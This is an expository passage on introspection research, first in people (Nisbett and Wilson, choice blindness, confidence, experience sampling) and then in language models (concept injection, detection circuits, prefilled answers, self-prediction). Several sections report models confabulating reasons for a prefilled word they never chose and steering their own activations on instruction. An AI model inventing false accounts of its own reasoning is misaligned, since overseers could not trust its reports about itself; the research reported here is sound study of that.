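If people explain themselves by applying a common-sense theory, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, someone who wasn't there should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk. Women read the application, rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such details would affect such ratings.

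The observers' guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. For ratings of intelligence, both groups were accurate. The readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly.

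Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. If Ruth says that a bank's salary offer tempted her, she may be right, but her report isn't evidence of awareness, because anyone could have guessed the same.

The job application study is weaker than it looks from those figures, because each correlation covers only five details and compares group averages. If the applicant's looks made some readers like her more and others like her less, the average effect could be close to zero even though every reader had described her own reaction correctly. Nisbett and Wilson also say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their participants did. They admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

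*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly notice that the last pair looks sheerer to her and that she is choosing it for that reason. She would have no way of noticing if its position had made it look sheerer. This distinction answers the stocking study's challenge to introspection, but it doesn't help Ruth, who wants to know what caused her choice.

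### Explaining a choice one did not make

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In most people, only the left half can speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to matching cards. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

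The half of P.S.'s brain that answered had not seen the snow. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, Gazzaniga proposed that an "interpreter" in the left half tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. P.S. apparently didn't notice anything missing from his explanation. But surgery had cut off the information he needed, so his case can't show how often people with intact brains also explain themselves without the information they need and don't notice.

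Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found something similar in ordinary people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting those they mentioned later. The researchers call this choice blindness.

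People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the swapped-in face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman they were now shown looked solemn.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of these results, on which the reasons people give for their real choices are also suspect. But accurate and mistaken reports can sound equally confident, so the similarity between invented and real reasons shows only that nobody can tell them apart by how they sound. Some people may also have changed their minds when they looked at the new face and accurately described what they liked about it. They would then have been wrong only about which face they had preferred a moment earlier.

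People can be wrong about what they used to think. In the essay experiments that Carruthers relies on, students argue for something they oppose and then report opposing it less. When Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked such students what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion.

Later experiments suggest that many people notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but could identify 84 per cent once the researchers had explained the trick. Ten people had never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen, which isn't confabulation because they weren't sincere.

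The results were less clear with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Twenty-three people could later identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, compared with 83 per cent for the photographs. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, which *Restoring sight in choice blindness* treats as evidence that they had noticed. But pupils may also widen at a mismatch the person is not aware of. People also miss some false outcomes even when researchers have told them to watch for these, so reluctance to speak cannot be the whole explanation. The 2005 experiment probably exaggerates how much people fail to notice, though nobody can say by how much.

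### What a guided interview recovers

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students and interviewed each student about one of their three swapped choices. The swapped photograph lay face down while an interviewer spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first and what had happened next, but never asked why. Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one, including swaps they identified only after learning about the trick. Counting only the swaps they noticed immediately, the figures were 32 per cent with an interview and 10 per cent without one.

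The interviewer knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this did no harm because the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. But transcripts don't record every tone of voice or facial expression.

A larger problem is that a student can detect a swap just by remembering the chosen face, and spending half an hour picturing a face should make it easier to remember. Ruth remembers which job she took but may still be wrong about why she took it. The experiment supports Mill's view that people can study a mental act through memory, and suggests that they can recover more of it with help, but it doesn't show that the reasons they recover are the real ones.

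### Doing better than an observer

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people's reports against the standard Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Participants made 100 choices between two homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices, allowing for people who used shortcuts such as looking at only one feature.

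In two studies of choices between homes, the weights people said they gave each feature and the weights they actually used had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86. For choices between films, the average correlation was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

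Other people then each observed all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. These observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what the participants had achieved without being paid for accuracy. So the participants knew something about their choices that observers could not work out from the choices or from common sense.

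This is evidence of privileged access and against the claim by Fields and colleagues that all self-knowledge is confabulatory. But it doesn't show that people watch themselves deciding. A participant may instead remember thinking "too much traffic", and Carruthers accepts that people learn about themselves from inner speech that nobody else can hear. Or she may find out how much size mattered to her by considering how much better a large home would be, much as Byrne says people find out what they want. Her answer would be right as long as her preferences hadn't changed, even if she remembered nothing about the choices.

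These results are compatible with those from 1977. The homes differed in nine listed features, and participants compared them deliberately, having been told to pay attention to how they chose. The questionnaire did not cover influences like the position of the stockings. People seem to know fairly well how much they cared about the things they were weighing, but not which other things affected them. Ruth can therefore put some trust in her sense of how much salary mattered to her, but much less in her belief that it made no difference which employer rang first.

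### Knowing when one is right

People can tell to some extent whether their own answers are right. In two experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people judged the movement of dots on a screen and rated their confidence, and they were more often right when they were more confident. The psychologist Joseph Hart found a similar pattern in memory in the 1960s. He asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, asked whether they felt they knew it. If they did, they were more likely to pick it out from a list afterwards.

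Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It differs from overall confidence, since someone who is 90 per cent sure of every answer has no sensitivity. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, misleading feedback changed people's overall confidence, even on a different task, without affecting their speed or accuracy.

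It is harder to separate sensitivity from how good someone is at the task. Suppose Ruth sees some dots clearly and always gets those right, sees the others faintly and guesses, and is confident only when she sees clearly. Her judgement of her own evidence is perfect. Over 100 trials, the results depend on how many are clear:

| Clear trials | Right answers | Confident when right | Confident when wrong |
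|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 50 of 75 (67 per cent) | 0 of 25 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 of 90 (89 per cent) | 0 of 10 |

The easier task makes her confidence look more informative, although she is judging her evidence equally well in both.

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau published a way to measure how well people's confidence tracks the accuracy of their answers. It uses signal detection theory, which treats each decision as a judgement based on noisy evidence. A number called *d′* measures how well a person's answers distinguish the two things they have to tell apart. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* an ideal judge would need to produce that person's confidence ratings. If someone's *d′* is 1.5 and their meta-*d′* is 1.2, the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is 0.8, so their confidence is less informative than their evidence would allow. Researchers can compare this ratio between people who differ in how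 good they are at the task.

Even a high ratio doesn't prove that a person has a second-order representation, such as "my answer was a guess". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that confidence can match accuracy when both depend on the same evidence about the task. A strong signal from the dots could make Ruth both right and confident without her brain representing anything about her own judgement. They also cite work by Asher Koriat suggesting that people may judge their memory by cues such as how familiar the material feels. The results therefore fit the view that people know themselves partly by attending to the world. They count against the view that a mind can learn nothing about its own reasoning, but they don't show that it has an inner observer of the kind Comte ridiculed.

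### What an experience is like

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their current sensations, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make large mistakes even about experiences they are having now, and even when they are paying attention. Many people, for instance, think they see a wide area clearly at any one moment. Daniel Dennett suggested a test in which a person looks straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card from the edge of their vision towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell which card it is.

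Schwitzgebel also asks how much detail there is in a mental image of one's own house, and whether thinking has a feel apart from words and pictures. People find such questions hard, and those who have studied them for years give opposite answers. Some of the disagreement may arise because people's experiences really do differ, but Schwitzgebel finds it implausible that this explains all of it, because people otherwise seem so alike.

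The card test shows that people wrongly believe they see their whole visual field clearly. They move their eyes to whatever they want to check, so everything they check looks clear. But they discover the mistake partly through introspection, by noticing how little of the card they can make out. Introspection can therefore correct some of its own errors when one report about experience conflicts with another.

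The psychologist Russell Hurlburt accepts that people's general claims about their experience are often wrong, but thinks they can describe single moments well. In his method, people carry a beeper that sounds at random and note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within a day, an interviewer helps them separate what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced. They get better at this over several days. In a 2008 study of 30 students by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, inner speech appeared in about a quarter of the sampled moments, but the share varied widely between people. Someone who believes they talk to themselves all day may find very little inner speech in their samples.

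Hurlburt also reports thoughts that come without words or images. If these reports are accurate, they are a problem for Carruthers, who thinks people know their thoughts only by interpreting things such as words, images and feelings. He can reply, as he does about inner speech, that people don't notice when they are interpreting themselves.

Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt interviewed a young woman, Melanie, together and published the conversations in 2007. Schwitzgebel remained doubtful about many of the details in her reports, since she might have misremembered the moment or been influenced by the questions. Neither man could compare her account with the experience itself. Hurlburt's beeper method removes some known causes of error, such as long delays and generalising from a few memorable cases, so it is reasonable to trust these reports more than answers to a questionnaire, though how much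 more is unknown.

### Traits and abilities

Ruth may also believe that she is calm, clever or indifferent to money. She can't observe these traits by introspection, because they concern how she behaves over months and years. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 earlier reviews of how well people's ratings of their abilities match their performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29.

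People judge some of their own traits more accurately than others. In a 2010 study by Simine Vazire, 165 people were rated by themselves, their friends and strangers, and Vazire compared the ratings with their behaviour in a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups were equally accurate about traits such as talkativeness. People feel their own worries directly, but they also have more reason than their friends to want to be clever, which may bias their ratings. The results for intelligence and creativity fit Ryle's view that some things are easier to learn about somebody else.

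### Whether training helps

If people miss much of what happens in their minds, it may be because they aren't paying attention to it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) compares this to an experiment in which people concentrating on another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris suggests that people would become conscious of some of the steps behind a judgement if they attended to them. Many kinds of therapy and meditation assume this, but he says there is very little direct evidence for it. He doesn't expect attention to reveal the low-level processes that carry out each step. Training might therefore help someone notice that she is judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, but not how her memory finds them.

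The evidence is better for training people to judge their own reliability. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people predict how well they would do on a memory task, then told them how well they had done. After only five rounds, the 164 participants in the first experiment predicted their performance more accurately and made better decisions about when to use reminders. A second experiment, with 416 participants, found the same benefit, but people who made predictions without feedback did not improve. So the training worked by giving people an outside record of their performance, as the recordings did for Ruth's memory of meetings, and they need not have become better at looking inward.

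In an earlier experiment, Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence instead of their answers. Ngai and Gilbert report that this feedback made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, even on a memory task they hadn't practised, but other researchers have criticised the findings.

Nobody has yet shown that training makes people better at identifying the causes of their choices. It is also hard to know who needs training. In the studies of homes and films, some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance, but their answers to questionnaires about self-insight did not predict how accurate they were.

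## Whether language models detect their own internal states

Schwitzgebel and Hurlburt had no way to compare Melanie's reports with her experiences. Researchers who study a language model can come closer, because they can put a known pattern into the model's activations and then ask the model about itself. A model could answer accurately just by imitating its training text, but if its answer changes when the researchers change only the activations, the activations must have affected the answer.

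### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this method concept injection. He works at Anthropic and tested the company's Claude models. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activations in one layer just before the answer began. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average. The result, a concept vector, is a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about "bread".
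2. In a new conversation, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations in the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
3. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
4. Another model judged the answer. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept.

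Suppose three of the thousands of activations were 5, 2 and 7 for "bread", and averaged 4, 2 and 3 for the other words. Subtracting gives 1, 0 and 4 for that part of the vector. At strength 2, Lindsey would add 2, 0 and 8 to the same three activations in the new conversation.

The order in step 4 matters because the "bread" vector makes a model more likely to mention bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was odd. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then claimed to detect a thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey did not count such answers as successes.

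Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was made at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-positive rate of 3 per cent would make no false claims in 100 trials only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably below 3 per cent.

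Opus 4.1 missed most injections, but some of those it missed still affected its answers. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, it wrote about the injected concept instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and injections did not increase the number of yes answers. The vector might also push the model towards mentioning bread, which it could do by claiming to have detected the concept. He therefore tried a prompt that told the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. But the explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the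 model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

The experiment confirms only that the model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also described an injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey had nothing to check this against, and he thinks the model may have invented such details.

### Prefilled answers and thoughts on request

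Models may also use information about their own states when nobody asks them to introspect. Users can write part of Claude's answer for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

The model accepted "bread" as its own answer more often if he had added the "bread" vector while it was reading the sentence. Adding the vector for some other word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled answer. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its activations before the answer, not just on whether "bread" suited the sentence. When those activations led it to accept the word, it was wrong, because it hadn't chosen "bread". It also invented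 a reason for the word, like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

This effect was strongest in a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injections at the two-thirds point, which worked best in the main experiment, had little effect here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

He also tested whether models can control their activations. He told a model to write out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the "aquariums" vector. They matched it more closely than they matched the vectors for other words. When he told the model not to think about aquariums, the match was weaker but often still closer than for other words. Every model he tested showed this difference between the two instructions. In Opus 4.1, the "aquariums" pattern had faded by the last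 layer, so it had almost no effect on the words the model wrote.

Controlling a state in this way doesn't require knowledge of it, as Lindsey points out. The instruction mentions aquariums, so a model that processes it will represent them. Anyone who read the prompt could make a good guess at what the activations would show.

### The circuit behind a detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model that produce these answers. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that tend to appear with particular kinds of text, and found that two groups mattered.

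Gate features, in the later layers, push the model towards answering no. They are active by default, which explains why the model rarely claims to detect an injection when there is none. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, each respond to changes in the activations along a particular direction. When an injection activates enough carriers, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer yes.

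The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the values they have after an injection, the model falsely claimed a detection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials.

Macar and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If that were so, adding the difference between two vectors and adding its exact opposite could not both produce detections. Both did for 23.3 per cent of the pairs they tested, which were made up of concepts that the model detected fairly often.

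The ability to detect an injection comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. Versions of OLMo, another open model, have been published from each stage of its training. OLMo could not tell the two kinds of trial apart after learning from good answers alone. It could do so only after a stage that trained it to favour the better of two answers.

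Assistant training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that it teaches them to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations and used a fairly weak injection. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent.

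In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector and added it to the activations whenever the model ran. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in the vector's training, with no false positives. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports and does not give it a new way to detect injections. A low detection rate can therefore mean that a model has the information but tends to answer no.

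### Better prompts and direct training

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a model's activations contain and what it reports. They added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about it, so the model could rely only on stored results from its earlier processing.

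When the researchers asked a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. They then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information from earlier text stays available inside a model. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. They also estimated from each layer what the model would answer if it stopped there. The estimates with and without an injection differed most around layer 60 of 64, and the difference shrank sharply in the last few layers.

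Prompts clearly affect what models report, but an accurate explanation is neither necessary nor always helpful. This is evidence against the idea that the document helped by teaching the model about itself. The figures above correspond to an accuracy of 70 per cent, averaged over trials with and without an injection. With the same document, accuracy was 84 per cent when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. It was also 84 per cent when the document was meaningless filler and the question vaguely asked whether a concept seemed salient. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the accurate document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

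Fine-tuning produces higher detection rates. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) added the vector to DeepSeek-7B only at the last token of the prompt. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 1 of 240 trials. Rivera trained it on 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others. At the lowest injection strength, it detected and named 17 of the 20. At the highest, it named only 11, often failing because it had begun to repeat itself. In 60 trials without an injection, it never falsely claimed to detect one.

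Training made it much easier for this model to meet Lindsey's requirement that a model claim a detection before naming the concept. Its training examples all used the sentence "I detect an injected thought about", followed by the concept. The model still had to choose correctly between that sentence and a denial. Rivera does not claim that the model represents its own state, and acknowledges that it may have learned only to match patterns of activations with words.

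The skill also seems to be narrow. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100 per cent accuracy and name them with 84 per cent. Training in detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training much improved the model's ability to control a concept in its activations.

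### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

A model can name an injected concept without introspecting, because injecting the vector for "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models get the name right this way. In their view, models do detect that something unusual has happened, but not which concept was injected.

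They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Neither model claimed a detection in the few dozen trials without an injection.

Qwen's wrong guesses do not seem to come from a vague sense of the injected concept. Such a sense should produce close guesses, such as "sea" for "ocean", but 75 per cent of the wrong guesses were "apple", and the others also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones often came later, after as many as 43 words on average for injections in one layer.

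Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming much more than detection. In one experiment, they made the injected word appear earlier in the conversation as if the model had said it, which helped the model name the concept more than detect the injection. In another, they stopped adding the vector when the answer began. The model claimed detections about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. These results fit Macar and colleagues' finding that detection and naming use largely separate parts of the model.

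The experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. After they removed the vector, their model could often pick the right concept from a list of nine. In the best condition, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", though it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects that make a word more likely without the model recognising the word as injected. If they are right, the naming results add little to the case for introspection, which then depends mostly on the yes-or-no answer.

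That answer has problems too. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, and for injections in many layers it said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. With a strong injection in layer 30, Qwen said in 29 per cent of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But in that layer and some others, it claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it agreed to any of these false statements, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of introspection.

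The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* proposes an explanation that doesn't involve introspection. Injections may make models less sure of any firm answer. A model normally gives a firm no when asked about injected thoughts, so becoming less sure would move it towards yes. The model would then name the right concept because the injected vector is still making that word more likely.

Lindsey's check with unrelated questions could have missed such an effect, because he counted yes answers. Models score each possible next word, and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" determines their relative probabilities. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If "yes" started 3 below "no", its probability rises from 5 to 73 per cent. If it started 10 below, as it might when the question is whether the Earth is flat, its probability rises from 0.005 to 0.25 per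 cent, and the answer will almost always still be no.

The post therefore measured the scores themselves in 14 open models. On average, injections moved the scores for the question about injected thoughts and for the factual questions by about the same amount. They also tended to push strong yes answers towards no. When asked whether it detected a thought about oceans, the model was as inclined to say yes after an injection of "masquerades" as after an injection of "oceans".

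Individual models differed widely from the average. In some, injections shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts much more than answers to the factual questions, and in others much less. In the middle layers of their two large models, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made "yes" less likely on factual questions, the opposite of what growing uncertainty would predict. Growing uncertainty may explain the results in some models, but it doesn't explain them in all.

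### An injected thought or just an unusual state

In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are always both true or both false, so his results cannot show which one a model detects. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi.

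In the first test, models could choose only between an injected thought and no injected thought. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11 per cent of trials with a real one, 49 per cent of trials with the altered prompt, and none of the trials with neither. But with only these two options, "injected thought" is not an unreasonable description of what the altered prompt did.

The harder test was to offer the altered prompt as a third option. These are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B to one version of the question, in per cent:

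| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
| Altered the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

Llama was more than twice as likely to answer "injection" after a real injection as after an altered prompt, so its answers distinguished the two to some extent. But after a real injection, it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection. It also failed to report most of the altered prompts, even though the text contained the instructions about the concept. With another version of the question, it did little better than chance.

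Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be detecting only that something is irregular. Their test may have been harder than necessary, because they got Llama's most accurate answers in the main version by injecting concepts in layer 2 of 80. An injection so close to the input may have much the same effect as changing the words, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can change those models' activations.

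Even tests of the same model can give conflicting results. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama 3.1 405B sometimes detected an injection and named the concept, but another forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports that the model never met Lindsey's full standard.

In the December review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He examined how far models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their answers, and how much of the evidence has simpler explanations. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. He doesn't rule out introspection, and he notes that outsiders cannot directly test the models most likely to have it. But since open models can produce similar results without it, he thinks researchers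 inside the companies must now show that theirs are different. The 20 per cent figure comes from a model that Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable ones, so it is weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

### Neurofeedback for models

Other researchers have tested models by giving them feedback, like the feedback the meditators got from watching a graph of their own brain activity. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed a model a series of sentences, each labeled 0 or 1 depending on how the model's own activations had responded to it. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

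Singh and colleagues point out that the model may have predicted the labels from the sentences alone. Some of the labels came from a direction in the activations that separated ethical from unethical actions, so the model could have learned from the examples that 1 goes with bad behaviour and then judged each new sentence by its meaning. To test this, they took labels from an arbitrary direction with no such meaning. These labels still depended on the model's activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

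Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions that captured the largest differences between the model's responses to the sentences. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given the words but none of the model's later processing. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. Success on this task therefore doesn't require privileged access, although a model could in principle have such access as well as information from the words.

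Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations to match a label. But if the label stands for kindness, a model can match it by writing a kind sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, prevented this by telling a model to output the same sentence 50 times. They gave it a score from 0 to 100 each time, which measured, for instance, how positive the sentence appeared from the model's activations. They told the model to raise the score but not what it measured, and nobody could have worked that out from the conversation alone.

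In some sessions the score rewarded positive activations, in others negative ones, and in others it was random. For sentiment in the middle layer, the activations became more positive in all three cases, so the feedback was not the main cause. The researchers then compared the sessions that rewarded opposite things, across four models, three kinds of content and five layers, for both the activations and what the models said about the sentence. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. The effects were all small and were concentrated in one model and in the sentences about sentiment.

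Forty-five is many more than chance would produce, so the feedback probably had some effect. But the models did not reliably control activations that they could identify only from the inside. People and animals can learn this kind of control with real-time feedback on their brain activity. Aoki and colleagues tested only fairly small open models and warn that failure on this task doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

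### What would show second-order representation

Even a model that always detected injections and never confused them with altered prompts might not represent its own states. Lindsey requires the model's report to be accurate, to depend on the state, and not to come from rereading the model's own words. The model must also have a second-order representation, such as "I am having a thought about bread", before it reports the thought. He offers only indirect evidence for this last requirement, arguing that the "bread" vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so something in the model must first register that its state is unusual.

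Singh and colleagues reply that a very simple mechanism could do that. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. It would detect many injections, and its reports would depend on the state in the right way. But it would be no more a representation of the model's own thinking than a metal strip that bends in the heat is a thought about temperature. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would count for more:

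- The supposed representation should appear whenever its content is true. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality and not only to added vectors.
- The rest of the model should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to express less confidence in an answer.
- It should follow what it represents and not a cue that usually comes with it. If it means "someone altered my activations", it should stay silent when the activations are large for some other reason, and respond to an alteration that leaves their size unchanged.

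Suppose researchers found a pattern that passed all three tests and switched it off. If the model could still do its ordinary tasks but neither reported disturbances nor became more cautious after them, that would be strong evidence of a separate process for monitoring itself. This standard is harder to apply to people, but Singh and colleagues think it is realistic for language models because researchers can observe all of a model's computation.

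A model that failed these tests might still know something about itself. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea of an inner monitor, but they accept that models could more easily have the kinds of self-knowledge that Carruthers and Byrne describe, which come from interpreting oneself or from considering the world.

The circuit that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma does not yet meet the standard. Many of its gate features are also active when the model gives an ordinary negative answer to a question, so they seem to represent "no" rather than anything about the model's state. Some of the evidence carriers respond to the topic of the injected concept, such as geology for "granite", and others to exclamations and changes of subject. Together these features can detect a disturbance, but none of them obviously represents it as something happening inside the model.

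## Whether a language model knows itself better than an outside observer does

Most questions about a language model concern its behaviour and its reasons rather than its activations, and researchers can also study that behaviour and those reasons from outside. If being the system helps it understand itself, the model should still answer such questions better than an outsider with the same information. Nisbett and Wilson applied this standard to people when they compared readers' reports with observers' guesses.

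### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this standard into a test for language models. They asked a model about an answer it would give, without letting it answer first. For example, they showed it the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the word it would write next. A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". They also asked whether its next number would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

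The main experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on thousands of these questions, with correct answers about its own behaviour.
2. Fine-tune a different model on the same number of questions and answers, all about the first model.
3. Ask both models about the first model's behaviour on tasks that neither saw in training.

These are the results for two of the models, in per cent of correct predictions:

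| Model to predict | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but it predicted Llama much worse than Llama predicted itself. More training didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving at around 35 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

The models needed training to predict their own behaviour well. At first, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then changed the trained model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, with no questions about how it would behave. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7 per cent, so it had not simply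 memorised facts about itself.

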